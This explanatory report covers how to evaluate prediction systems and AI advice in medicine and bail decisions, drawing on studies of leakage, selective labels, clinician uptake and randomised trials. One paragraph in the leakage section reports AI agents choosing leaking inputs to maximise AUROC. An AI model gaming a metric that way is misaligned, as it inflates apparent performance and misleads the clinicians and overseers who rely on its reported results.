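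Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records can make the model look better than it is. A judge may have jailed someone with a short criminal record because of a threat made in court, which isn't in the data. Released defendants with equally short records would then be safer on average than the jailed ones.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Their method, contraction, works if courts assign cases to judges without regard to risk, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000, of whom 120 reoffend. The model picks the 200 defendants it rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 900 and jails them, which leaves 700, as many as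 the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all 700, so the court knows how many reoffended. If 95 did, the model's decisions led to 25 fewer reoffenders per 1,000 defendants than the strict judge's.

Contraction can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's, because there are no outcomes for the 100 people that judge jailed. The model also benefits because the judge had already jailed those 100, some of whom the model might have released. And if the lenient judge gets easier cases, perhaps because serious charges go to a particular court, the comparison favours the model. A randomised study doesn't need a lenient judge, but contraction can use records that courts already have.

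### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Besides the outcomes missing because of selective labels, test data can contain outcomes that treatment has changed. Suppose a warning system flags 100 patients on a ward, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the deteriorations, so only ten patients get worse. The records show ten correct warnings and 90 false alarms, but 30 of those apparent false alarms were for patients who stayed well because of the treatment.

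With a threshold of 20%, each unnecessary treatment counts as a quarter of a missed case. On the recorded outcomes, the system scores 10 − 90/4, or −12.5 patients, which is worse than treating nobody. Using what would have happened without treatment gives 40 − 60/4, or 25, so the more effective the treatment is, the worse the system looks in the records.

An analyst who tried to correct the model by matching its predictions to the records could harm patients. Flagged patients appear to have a 10% risk in the records, so the analyst might lower their predictions to 10%. The predictions would then be below the 20% threshold, staff would stop treating the patients, and 40 of them would deteriorate instead of 10.

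The same thing can happen before anyone has used the system, if staff already treat high-risk patients well. A model trained on their records learns that these patients rarely deteriorate. This predicts outcomes under current care well and may help a manager plan how many beds the ward needs, but it is dangerous to use it to decide who can go without treatment.

In the sepsis studies, treatment can make an alert look more or less accurate than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient meets part of the Sepsis-3 definition, which can make the alert look correct. If the antibiotics then prevent organ damage, the patient doesn't meet the rest of the definition, and the alert looks false. The alerts were live during the study by Wong and colleagues, who warn that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They point out that the rate of sepsis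 didn't change after the new version arrived and that staff were already used to alerts from the old one. This is reassuring, although the rate could also have stayed the same because opposite effects cancelled out.

If a model runs silently, with staff unable to see its predictions, its alerts can't change the outcomes. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Even in a silent test, treatment that staff would have given anyway affects the outcomes.

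### What an evaluator can check

Leakage is the easiest of these problems to find, because an evaluator can look for it in the records. The evaluator first writes down when a prediction has to be ready and when each input enters the record. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic check for AI agents that build clinical prediction models. It rejects any input that isn't available by the time of the prediction, combines other inputs that aren't all available by then, or has no documented origin.

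Checking only the names of inputs can miss a leak. In one test on artificial data, Bao and colleagues renamed the columns that leaked, for example by calling length of stay a "severity index". A filter that looked for suspicious names caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and in none afterward, while the check on origins still caught it in all ten.

Agents also need to be told when the prediction will be made. In September 2026, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose leaking inputs in all ten runs when told only to maximise AUROC. When told to predict at admission, neither chose them in any run. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided them in all three of its runs without being told to predict at admission.

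The next step is to score only the predictions made before staff recognised the problem. No single entry in the record marks that moment, so it's best to report results for several cut-offs, such as the first test and the first antibiotic, as both sepsis studies did. The evaluator should also apply a comparable cut-off to patients who never developed the condition. Otherwise the model's highest score is taken from the whole stay for patients without the condition, but only from the hours before recognition for patients with it. The model then has more chances to give a high score to patients without the condition, which makes it look worse than it is.

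Finally, the evaluator can refit the model without the leaking inputs and measure how much net benefit remains. Bao and colleagues did this for models that predict death in hospital. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a single medical centre, and records from 12 Chinese hospitals. The leaking inputs included length of stay and procedures, which nobody knows in full until later in the stay. The table gives net benefit at a 5% threshold.

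| | MIMIC-IV | 12 Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 430,731 | 1,793,961 |
| Net benefit with leaking inputs | 0.0138 | 0.0024 |
| Net benefit after refitting without them | 0.0085 | 0.0013 |

In MIMIC-IV, the apparent benefit was equivalent to identifying 138 patients who would die per 10,000 admissions, with no false alarms. Without the leak it fell to 85, a drop of 38%. In the Chinese hospitals the drop was 46%. The leak had raised the AUROC in MIMIC-IV by only 0.07, so someone who looked only at the AUROC could easily have underestimated how much the leak inflated the benefit.

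The refitted models still had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold from 2% to 10%, though in the Chinese hospitals the smallest margin was only 0.0006. Bao and colleagues chose which inputs counted as available, and independent experts have not yet checked those choices. The researchers also didn't compare the models with the hospitals' doctors, who may already have been giving extra care to many of the patients the models flagged.

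## How people act on a system's advice

When people review a system's advice, the gain is the number of beneficial changes they accept minus the number of harmful ones. Uptake, the share of all suggested changes that they accept, doesn't determine this gain. System B from the earlier example would correct 120 mistakes and spoil 90 right decisions in every 1,000 cases. The three reviewers below each accept 126 of its 210 changes, an uptake of 60%.

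| | Beneficial changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning reviewer | 108 | 18 | 90 |
| Indifferent reviewer | 72 | 54 | 18 |
| Misguided reviewer | 48 | 78 | −30 |

Over-reliance means accepting harmful changes, and under-reliance means rejecting beneficial ones. The indifferent reviewer does both, missing 48 corrections and adding 54 new mistakes. If this reviewer trusted the system completely, the gain would rise only from 18 to 30, far below what the discerning reviewer achieves at the original uptake.

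### Two clinics in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) recorded which advice health workers took at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 health workers had a three-year diploma, and people with this training may be the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics. For each patient, a health worker wrote a plan with a provisional diagnosis, the tests to order and the treatment to give depending on the results. A large language model, prompted to act as a supervising physician, gave feedback on the plan. The health worker then revised it, so each patient had two plans by the same person, one from before the feedback and one from after.

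Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Research staff also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025. Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first during the first few weeks, so the analysis of their ratings uses only the 491 later visits.

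The health workers changed their diagnoses in 41% of plans, their tests in 33% and their prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the feedback helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although 56% of them agreed when they finished the study that its feedback had contained errors. They had to write an explanation to report an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

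The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, even though its prompt asked for brevity. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's own. About 53% would have moved the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed 34% of all the suggestions. The table shows how many they followed per 100 patients, excluding the unclear ones.

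| Suggestions about | Followed, closer to physician | Followed, further from physician |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 25 of 49 (52%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |
| Laboratory tests | 18 of 37 (48%) | 22 of 49 (45%) |
| Advice to the patient | 12 of 36 (34%) | 2 of 16 (11%) |
| History and examination | 18 of 73 (24%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| All | 74 of 198 (37%) | 44 of 132 (34%) |

Overall, the health workers were only slightly more likely to follow a suggestion that would bring their plans closer to the physician's than one that would not. They were more selective about prescriptions and advice to patients. The laboratory test suggestions they followed moved their plans further from the physician's on balance, because the model had made more bad suggestions than good ones and the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing among them.

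### Why the evaluators disagreed

The physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans and in almost as many of the assisted ones. The feedback reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share that left out care instructions by 2.2 points, from 41%. It had no detectable effect on missing or incorrect diagnoses, and it increased the number of tests the physicians considered useless from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The physicians judged the two plans equally harmful for about half of the patients.

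The blinding wasn't perfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to favour the plan they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

Three academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, with two reviewers per patient, and were more impressed. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the feedback changed the share of plans with each problem, according to the reviewers and to the physicians who had treated those patients.

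| | Academic reviewers | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |

All three of the reviewers' reductions were statistically significant, but none of the treating physicians' were. Chance could explain part of the gap because the sample had only 59 patients. The two groups nearly agreed about long-term harm. The patients were also unusual because Abaluck and colleagues had chosen those whose treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

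Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. In one example, the health worker had diagnosed a joint problem and planned to prescribe naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The model's first recommendation was to recheck the patient's blood pressure, which was 163/107, and to treat it if it stayed high. The prompt had described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

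The academic reviewers valued such changes more than the treating physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the treating physicians had met the patients, and may have thought that blood pressure treatment wouldn't help with the immediate complaint, wasn't what the patient wanted or was unlikely to work in the long run. The study doesn't show which group was right.

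More generally, a review of written notes can miss a symptom that the health worker never asked about, because the note can still look consistent and complete. A language model that improves the note will then impress a reviewer who sees nothing else. That is probably not the whole explanation here, because the academic reviewers also had the physician's notes and the test results.

Incomplete notes led to some of the model's poor suggestions. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of each patient along with the health worker's plan, it made about ten more suggestions about laboratory tests per 100 patients that would bring the plan closer to the physician's, and seven fewer that would move it further away. But counting suggestions of all kinds, it still made about 125 per 100 patients that would move the plan further away, compared with 132 before.

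The test results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. The table counts only patients whose status was known. "Unneeded tests" are tests ordered for patients who tested negative or had no relevant symptoms.

| | Patients with the condition | Cases tested, before → after feedback | Unneeded tests, before → after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 → 12 | 300 → 278 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 → 3 | 25 → 38 |
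| Anaemia | 49 | 4 → 5 | 37 → 60 |

In total, the feedback led to tests for one more patient with a condition and 14 more without. The tests are cheap, about 50 cents for a urine test, so the extra testing could still be worthwhile. In the malaria case, a health worker misapplied good advice. The model's feedback was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

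The same data are a reason not to assume the physicians' plans were correct. The physicians ordered tests for only 16 of the 79 cases, fewer than the health workers did, although they also ordered less than half as many unneeded tests. Some suggestions that moved a plan away from the physician's may therefore have been good. But neither the test results nor the physicians' ratings support the health workers' belief that the feedback improved care in 95% of visits.

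### Nurses and misleading predictions

The health workers in Kano had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly flawed. In an experiment at Ohio State University, participants were much more easily influenced. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI help, a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. They rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale, and did well if they rated emergencies higher than other cases.

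In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases on their own. A loss of 100% therefore suggests that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss suggests that they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

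In every condition, participants could see the vital signs and laboratory results they needed to catch the misleading predictions. Without the AI, they easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm struggled with. Explanations didn't solve the problem. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed any effect of the explanatory annotations.

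The AI could still improve nurses' performance on average. If every prediction were either as good or as bad as those extremes, it would do so as long as more than roughly 60% to 70% were the good kind. A system that is right 90% of the time would be well above that threshold, but it would make nurses much worse at assessing the other 10% of patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients, so the researchers recommend reporting results separately for good, mediocre and poor predictions.

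### When people and AI together beat either alone

If people can't filter out a system's mistakes, it may be better to let the system decide alone. Keeping a person involved improves decisions only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Many studies only compare the two together with the person alone, which tests whether adding the AI helps. AI-STREAM, for example, compared a radiologist with and without AI, so it doesn't show how well the AI would have done by itself.

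Amin and colleagues review mixed evidence on AI advice. They cite gains in medical imaging, image classification and a large call-centre deployment, but also an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Their theory of correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent, explains how both results could occur. A doctor who sees a shadow on an X-ray may feel much more certain after an AI flags the image, even if the AI is responding to the same shadow.

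In the earlier forecasting example, a person working alone had an expected loss of 0.5. There, what everyone knows in advance has a precision of 1, and so does the person's own evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so better evidence has a higher precision. Now add an AI whose evidence has precision a, and suppose the person already has a share λ of that evidence but treats all of it as new. The loss becomes

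loss = 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = 2 + a

The first term is what the loss would be if the AI's evidence were all new. The second is the extra loss from overlap, which includes both the missing information and the double counting.

This penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model 1 has a precision of 1, but the person already has 60% of its evidence. Model 2 has a precision of 0.2, but all its evidence is new to the person.

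| Expected loss | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Person who allows for the overlap | 0.444 | 0.455 |
| Person who ignores the overlap | 0.467 | 0.455 |

Model 1 is much better alone and slightly better for someone who uses it perfectly, so it would rank higher on both a benchmark and a calculation of marginal value. But Model 2 is the better adviser for someone who ignores the overlap.

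The formula also shows when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps the person. At 60% overlap, an AI with a precision below 0.4 makes the person do worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the two together beat either alone, and above 1.2 the AI does better alone. Once the overlap exceeds 75%, the two together can't beat both at any precision. These cut-offs depend on the precisions chosen for the example, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work.

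In this model, someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would always do at least as well as the AI alone, so the only reason to remove the person is that they misuse the advice. A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because if it learns more from the same sources, it picks up new and redundant evidence in about the same proportions as before. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and helping people recognise which part of the advice is new to them, through instruction or better interfaces.

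People may also put in less effort when they get advice. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) planned an experiment on this. Online participants would use an AI's stated probability to help judge whether statements are true. One question is whether participants look up fewer statements when the AI is confident.

Their plan includes a rule for dividing the work, which compares the probability the AI gives its answer with how often people are right after seeing that probability. If the AI gives an answer a 95% probability and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, the AI should decide alone. If it gives 60% and people who see that are right 75% of the time, the people should decide. When precise probabilities make people stop checking, it may be better to show them something vaguer. The rule needs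 data on people's accuracy with the advice, which a test of the AI alone can't provide.

### More alerts than people can handle

How often people follow a system's advice can also depend on how the system is set up. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model a judge who sees risk scores for some defendants. In one version, the judge follows the scores more often after seeing them in a larger share of cases. In another, the judge follows them less often as they flag more people as high risk, and in the third, the judge follows them less often after seeing them make more errors. Raji and Liu base these assumptions on research in psychology and economics, and don't measure the size of each effect.

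If staff act on a smaller share of alerts when they receive too many, a more sensitive system can help fewer patients. Suppose one system flags 100 patients on a ward, 40 of them ill, and another flags 200, 50 of them ill. Staff who acted on every alert would treat more ill patients with the second system. If they act on 80% of the first system's alerts but only 60% of the second's, they treat 32 ill patients with the first and 30 with the second.

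Even people who want to follow every alert may not have time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which an alert makes a person more likely, but not certain, to request help, and some people request help without an alert. In its example, 60% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people in a population of 100 request a service. Suppose people's chances of needing it are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and an algorithm ranks them perfectly. The service has 20 places and allocates them at random if more than 20 people apply.

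| Share flagged | Requests | People served | People served who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves places empty. Flagging 20% fills them exactly, but flagging 30% is slightly better because the extra applicants are more likely to need the service than the unflagged people they displace. Above 30%, the additional people flagged have less need and start to displace those with more. With 40 places, flagging 60% would be best and would serve 26 people in need, compared with about 18 at 30%. A threshold chosen only from the algorithm's accuracy can't account for the number of places.

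Capacity can also determine which model is better. Chan and colleagues simulated sepsis alerts using records from eight New York hospitals. They compared the second version of Epic's sepsis model (AUROC 0.826) with a model they had trained themselves (AUROC 0.806). In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift. Each patient has a 10% chance of needing a check if there is no alert and a 60% chance if there is one. Each model used the threshold that worked best for it at a given capacity.

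When the physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients per shift, the model with the lower AUROC identified 13% more sepsis cases in time on average, and up to 23% more. As in the earlier flight-delay example, it was better at finding cases among the highest scores. But here flagged patients also compete for attention with patients other staff are worried about.

The 10% and 60% figures are estimates made with a clinician at the hospital system. The simulation also assumes that the physician assistant chooses at random among the patients who need a check. If staff checked the highest-scoring patients first, flagging too many would do less harm. A hospital could replace these assumptions with its own records of how many alerts staff receive, how many they act on and which patients they check anyway.

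## Study designs that compare decisions with and without the system

Simulations of alerts depend on guesses about how people will respond to them. Researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the system to replace those guesses with evidence. The main study designs differ in what researchers observe and what they assume.

| Design | What researchers observe | What they have to assume |
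|---|---|---|
| Replay on past cases | What the system would have recommended | People would follow it, and the records show how its choices would have turned out |
| Silent running | What the system recommends in real time, while staff decide without seeing it | People would follow it |
| Paired decisions | One person's decision on a case before and after advice | The first decision is what the person would have done with no advice on the way |
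| Advice in randomly chosen cases | Real decisions and outcomes with and without advice | Advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on others |
| Advice for randomly chosen workers or sites | The same, for whole caseloads | The two groups don't share advice, and there are enough workers or sites to even out their differences |
| Staggered roll-out | Decisions and outcomes as sites start at different times | Without the system, early and late sites would have changed in the same way |

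### Before anyone sees the advice

Replay is the design that takes the fewest resources. Researchers run the system on old records, limited to the information available at the time of the decision, and examine the cases where it disagrees with the original decision. They can repeat this for every new model. The main obstacle is selective labels, which means the records often lack outcomes for the decisions the system would change.

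*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical methods that fill such gaps by comparing similar people who received different decisions. These methods are unreliable if similar people always received the same decision, or if decision-makers acted on something that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looked. Analysts can't tell from the records whether such hidden reasons exist, but they can calculate how far hidden reasons of a given strength could shift the result.

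Silent running shows whether the system handles incomplete live data and whether its advice would arrive in time to be useful. It also prevents some of the leakage that can spoil a replay. But like replay, it doesn't show whether staff would use the advice. Researchers may also find it hard to withhold the advice if the system flags a patient who seems to be in danger and whom staff have overlooked.

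### Two decisions by the same person

In a paired design, a person decides a case, gets the system's advice and then decides again, as the health workers in Kano did. The patient and the health worker are the same both times, so differences between patients or workers can't distort the comparison. Researchers can also see which decisions changed. However, at most one of the two decisions can take effect, so researchers can't compare their real outcomes to learn which was better.

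The first decision may differ from the one the person would have made outside the study. People who expect a second chance may put less thought into their first answer, which makes the advice look more useful than it is. Anchoring can have the opposite effect, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. People may also catch some of their own mistakes just by looking again, which researchers can measure by giving some participants a second look without advice.

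Participants may also learn during the study. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people become better at judging their own accuracy and an AI's when they find out the right answer after each case. Similarly, a health worker who has read a hundred critiques may write a better plan before seeing the next one. The difference between the plans written before and after the critique then shrinks, even if the system is the reason both improved.

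### Advice in half of the cases

If chance determines which cases come with advice, researchers can compare real decisions and their outcomes with and without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this for the decision a judicial officer makes after an arrest, which is whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. The judicial officer saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

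*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this trial to compare decisions made by a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone. The two errors it counts are a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The court never observes the second error directly because of selective labels.

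Randomisation still makes it possible to measure the difference in errors. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 135 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 605 |
| Cash bail, behaviour without it unknown | 250 | 260 |

The advice prevents 15 errors of the first kind. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so both should contain the same number of would-be offenders, meaning people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 300. Without advice, 150 of the 250 people given cash bail were would-be offenders, so the other 100 didn't need it. With advice, 165 of the 260 people given cash bail were would-be offenders, so the other 95 didn't need it. Total errors fall from 250 (150 + 100) to 230 (135 + 95).

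If there were only 200 would-be offenders in each group, the totals would be 350 and 330. The difference is 20 again, because the unknown number cancels out:

change in errors = change in (signature bond, new crime) − change in (signature bond, no new crime)

Here that is −15 − 5 = −20. If unnecessary cash bail is w times as bad as a release that leads to a crime, the analyst multiplies the second term by w. This weight equals the odds of the threshold probability in net benefit. The analyst can therefore use the trial to calculate the difference in net benefit between the two groups at any threshold, but not the net benefit of either group alone.

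The calculation requires the advice to affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants that they had a high risk score and this changed how they behaved. The prosecution and defence lawyers also had access to the scores, so some defendants may have heard about them. The calculation also requires that advice on one case not affect the judge's decisions on others. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

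### Why the AI alone is harder to judge

The formula never decided a case by itself in the trial, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. As with any replacement, only the cases where the formula and the judge disagree affect the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts for the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation.

| | Formula: signature bond | Formula: cash bail |
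|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The court knows what happened in the 195 cases where the judge was more lenient than the formula. Suppose 49 of those people, about a quarter, committed a new crime. The formula would have avoided the judge's 49 errors but set unnecessary cash bail for the other 146 people, a net increase of 97 errors. Nobody knows whether the 89 people for whom only the judge wanted cash bail would have committed a new crime without it. If none would have, the formula would have corrected 89 of the judge's errors. If all would have, it would have added 89 errors. The formula would therefore have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge.

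In this example the formula is worse even in the best case. If a third of the 195 had committed crimes, the formula could have made anywhere from 24 fewer errors to 154 more, so the data couldn't show whether it was better or worse.

The other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the recommendation, helps narrow the range. The share of cases in which only the judge wanted cash bail was 7.4%, compared with 9.4% when the judge did not see the recommendation, so outcomes were known for slightly more of the people the formula would release. With both errors weighted equally, the range is twice as wide as the share of cases with unknown outcomes, so it shrinks from about 19 percentage points to 15 or less. The range also tends to be narrow when the AI and the judge mostly agree.

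### What the bail trial found

The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months. A new crime followed in 25% of them. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but the judge set it in about 25%, both with and without seeing the recommendation. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's total error rate or in either kind of error. With about 950 cases in each group, the trial could have missed a benefit of one or two percentage points. But a much larger benefit was unlikely if the judge changed so few decisions. Even the best rule they found, showing the recommendation only for people with high scores and a warning of violence, would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

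Replacing the judge with the formula would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no significant reduction in releases that led to a new crime. Whether the formula is worse overall depends on how bad each error is. The data clearly favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime, a threshold probability of 64%. In a 2024 version of the paper, the ratio for violent crime is 0.35, a threshold of 26%. Below these ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the data didn't favour the formula at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

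They also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, by giving it the same information the formula uses and asking it to decide as a Dane County judge would. Its decisions were also harsher than the real judge's, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often in every group of defendants they examined.

These results are weak evidence of what current AI could do. The PSA is a simple points formula that the county adopted in 2017, and Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026. Both used a short list of facts about each defendant, while the judge held a hearing. A fairer test of a language model would give it the whole case file.

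The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the recommendations changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judicial officer saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the officer did not. But new crimes followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

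Two likely reasons are that the scores predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County and that bail itself had little effect. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. This exposes a limitation that Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge in their error rate. The rate counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime on bail. A judge could therefore make far fewer errors by this measure while preventing hardly any crime.

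### Advice for whole caseloads

A judge who sees the system's advice in only half of cases may respond to it differently from one who sees it in every case. Raji and Liu show that this can bias a trial in either direction. Suppose the use of cash bail would rise by 10 percentage points if judges always followed the advice. Judges who see the advice in half of their cases might follow it 40% of the time, so a trial that randomises by case would find a rise of 4 points. If judges who always see the advice get used to it and follow it 60% of the time, full adoption would produce a rise of 6 points, and the trial would underestimate the effect. If they instead grow tired of high-risk warnings and follow the advice only 30% of the time, full adoption would produce a rise of 3 points, and the trial would overestimate it.

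An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no significant sign that advice on one case affected decisions on others. Raji and Liu object that its test changed only the order of the cases, not the share that came with advice, so it couldn't have detected a judge who had adapted to that share.

Some researchers suggest randomising by decision-maker as well, so that some judges have the advice for all their cases and others for none. When they simulated different study designs using the Dane County data, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations relied on assumptions about how judges would react, so they show only how much the design could matter.

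Randomising by judge requires far more cases than randomising by case. If one judge has the advice and another doesn't, any difference in how strict they are will look like an effect of the advice. With 20 judges who decide 100 cases each, the 2,000 cases are still not fully independent. If 5% of the variation in decisions comes from differences between judges, a standard formula gives the equivalent of 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 336 independent cases.

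Workers who have the system can share what they learn from it with colleagues who don't. This contamination makes the two groups more alike. Randomising whole hospitals or courts reduces it but leaves fewer units to compare. Workers may also refuse to do the job without the system, which is a problem for trials of coding tools.

### Roll-outs in stages

An organisation that has already decided to adopt a system can still estimate its effect on decisions by introducing it at different sites at different times. The sites still waiting provide an estimate of what would have happened without it. This works best when the order is random. If the most enthusiastic hospitals go first, for example, they may have been improving anyway.

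Many studies have a single start date and compare the periods before and after it. Liu and colleagues describe one by the economist Alex Albright, about a Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011. The law required judges to consider a risk score and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without financial bail unless the judges gave a reason not to. Judges immediately became more lenient. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same risk level, by 30% at low risk and 62% at moderate risk.

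The sudden change is good evidence that the law affected decisions, but weaker evidence that the score did, because judges also had to start justifying their exceptions. Requiring reasons without providing a score might have had a similar effect.

If the model is updated during the study, so that early sites start with one version and late sites with the next, the comparison mixes the effect of having the system with the effect of the update. Researchers can freeze the version, but the result may then describe a model nobody uses any more. They can also allow updates, record which version gave each piece of advice, and treat the result as the effect of having whatever the supplier currently provides. That result better reflects what a hospital buys, but it is harder to apply to the next version.

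### Evaluating a predictor as a policy

Liu and colleagues argue that an organisation which introduces a predictor is changing its policy, and should evaluate it like any other policy change. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, and recommend measuring a predictor's effect on decisions separately from the effect of those decisions on outcomes, because the remedies differ. If people ignore good advice, the organisation should change how it presents the advice or trains its staff. If people follow the advice and outcomes don't improve, the organisation needs a better action to take.

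In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored recommendations about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, so even perfect predictions would have achieved little. But a weak predictor might improve outcomes by making decisions more consistent or by drawing more attention to them.

Evaluating the policy also means comparing the predictor with other ways to spend the money. Liu and colleagues cite research on a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. The research found that the system had weak effects or none, and that schools could direct help just as well using information about a pupil's school and district as using the individual scores. At Georgia State University, by contrast, a six-year randomised trial found that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advising as well as the predictions,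 so the extra advice may account for most of the rise.

An accurate predictor can direct help to people who benefit less from it than others would. Suppose mentoring reduces the dropout rate from 60% to 58% among the students at highest risk, and from 30% to 15% among those at moderate risk. A college with 100 places would prevent two dropouts if it ranked students by risk and 15 if it ranked them by expected benefit. Raji and colleagues accept that a college may still want to help the worst-off first, and that risk is easier to estimate than benefit. They want organisations to make that choice openly rather than by default, as often happens when they adopt an existing risk model.

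Predictive accuracy is sometimes enough, and the case for a trial is weaker, when the right action is obvious and people reliably take it. Raji and colleagues give the example of a rain forecast. Everybody knows that an umbrella keeps people dry, so only the weather is uncertain.

This kind of evaluation needs data that connects each prediction to the decision that followed and then to the outcome, and few organisations keep such data. New York City publishes extensive information about its tool for pretrial release but does not publish how release decisions change with the score.

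### When models change faster than trials

The practical objection to trials is that they are expensive and slow, and the model may be obsolete by the time they finish. In the Dane County trial, randomisation began in mid-2017 and the summary of the final results is dated January 2024. A developer may release several generations of a language model in that time. Liu and colleagues accept that experiments are costly and sometimes ethically difficult, and recommend combining them with studies that use existing data.

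Cheaper designs can show that a trial isn't worth running. One is to run the system silently, so that nobody acts on its advice. If it would disagree with staff in only 1% of cases, giving them its recommendations is unlikely to change many decisions. If it disagrees often but its advice usually arrives too late, the developer can fix the delay before running a trial.

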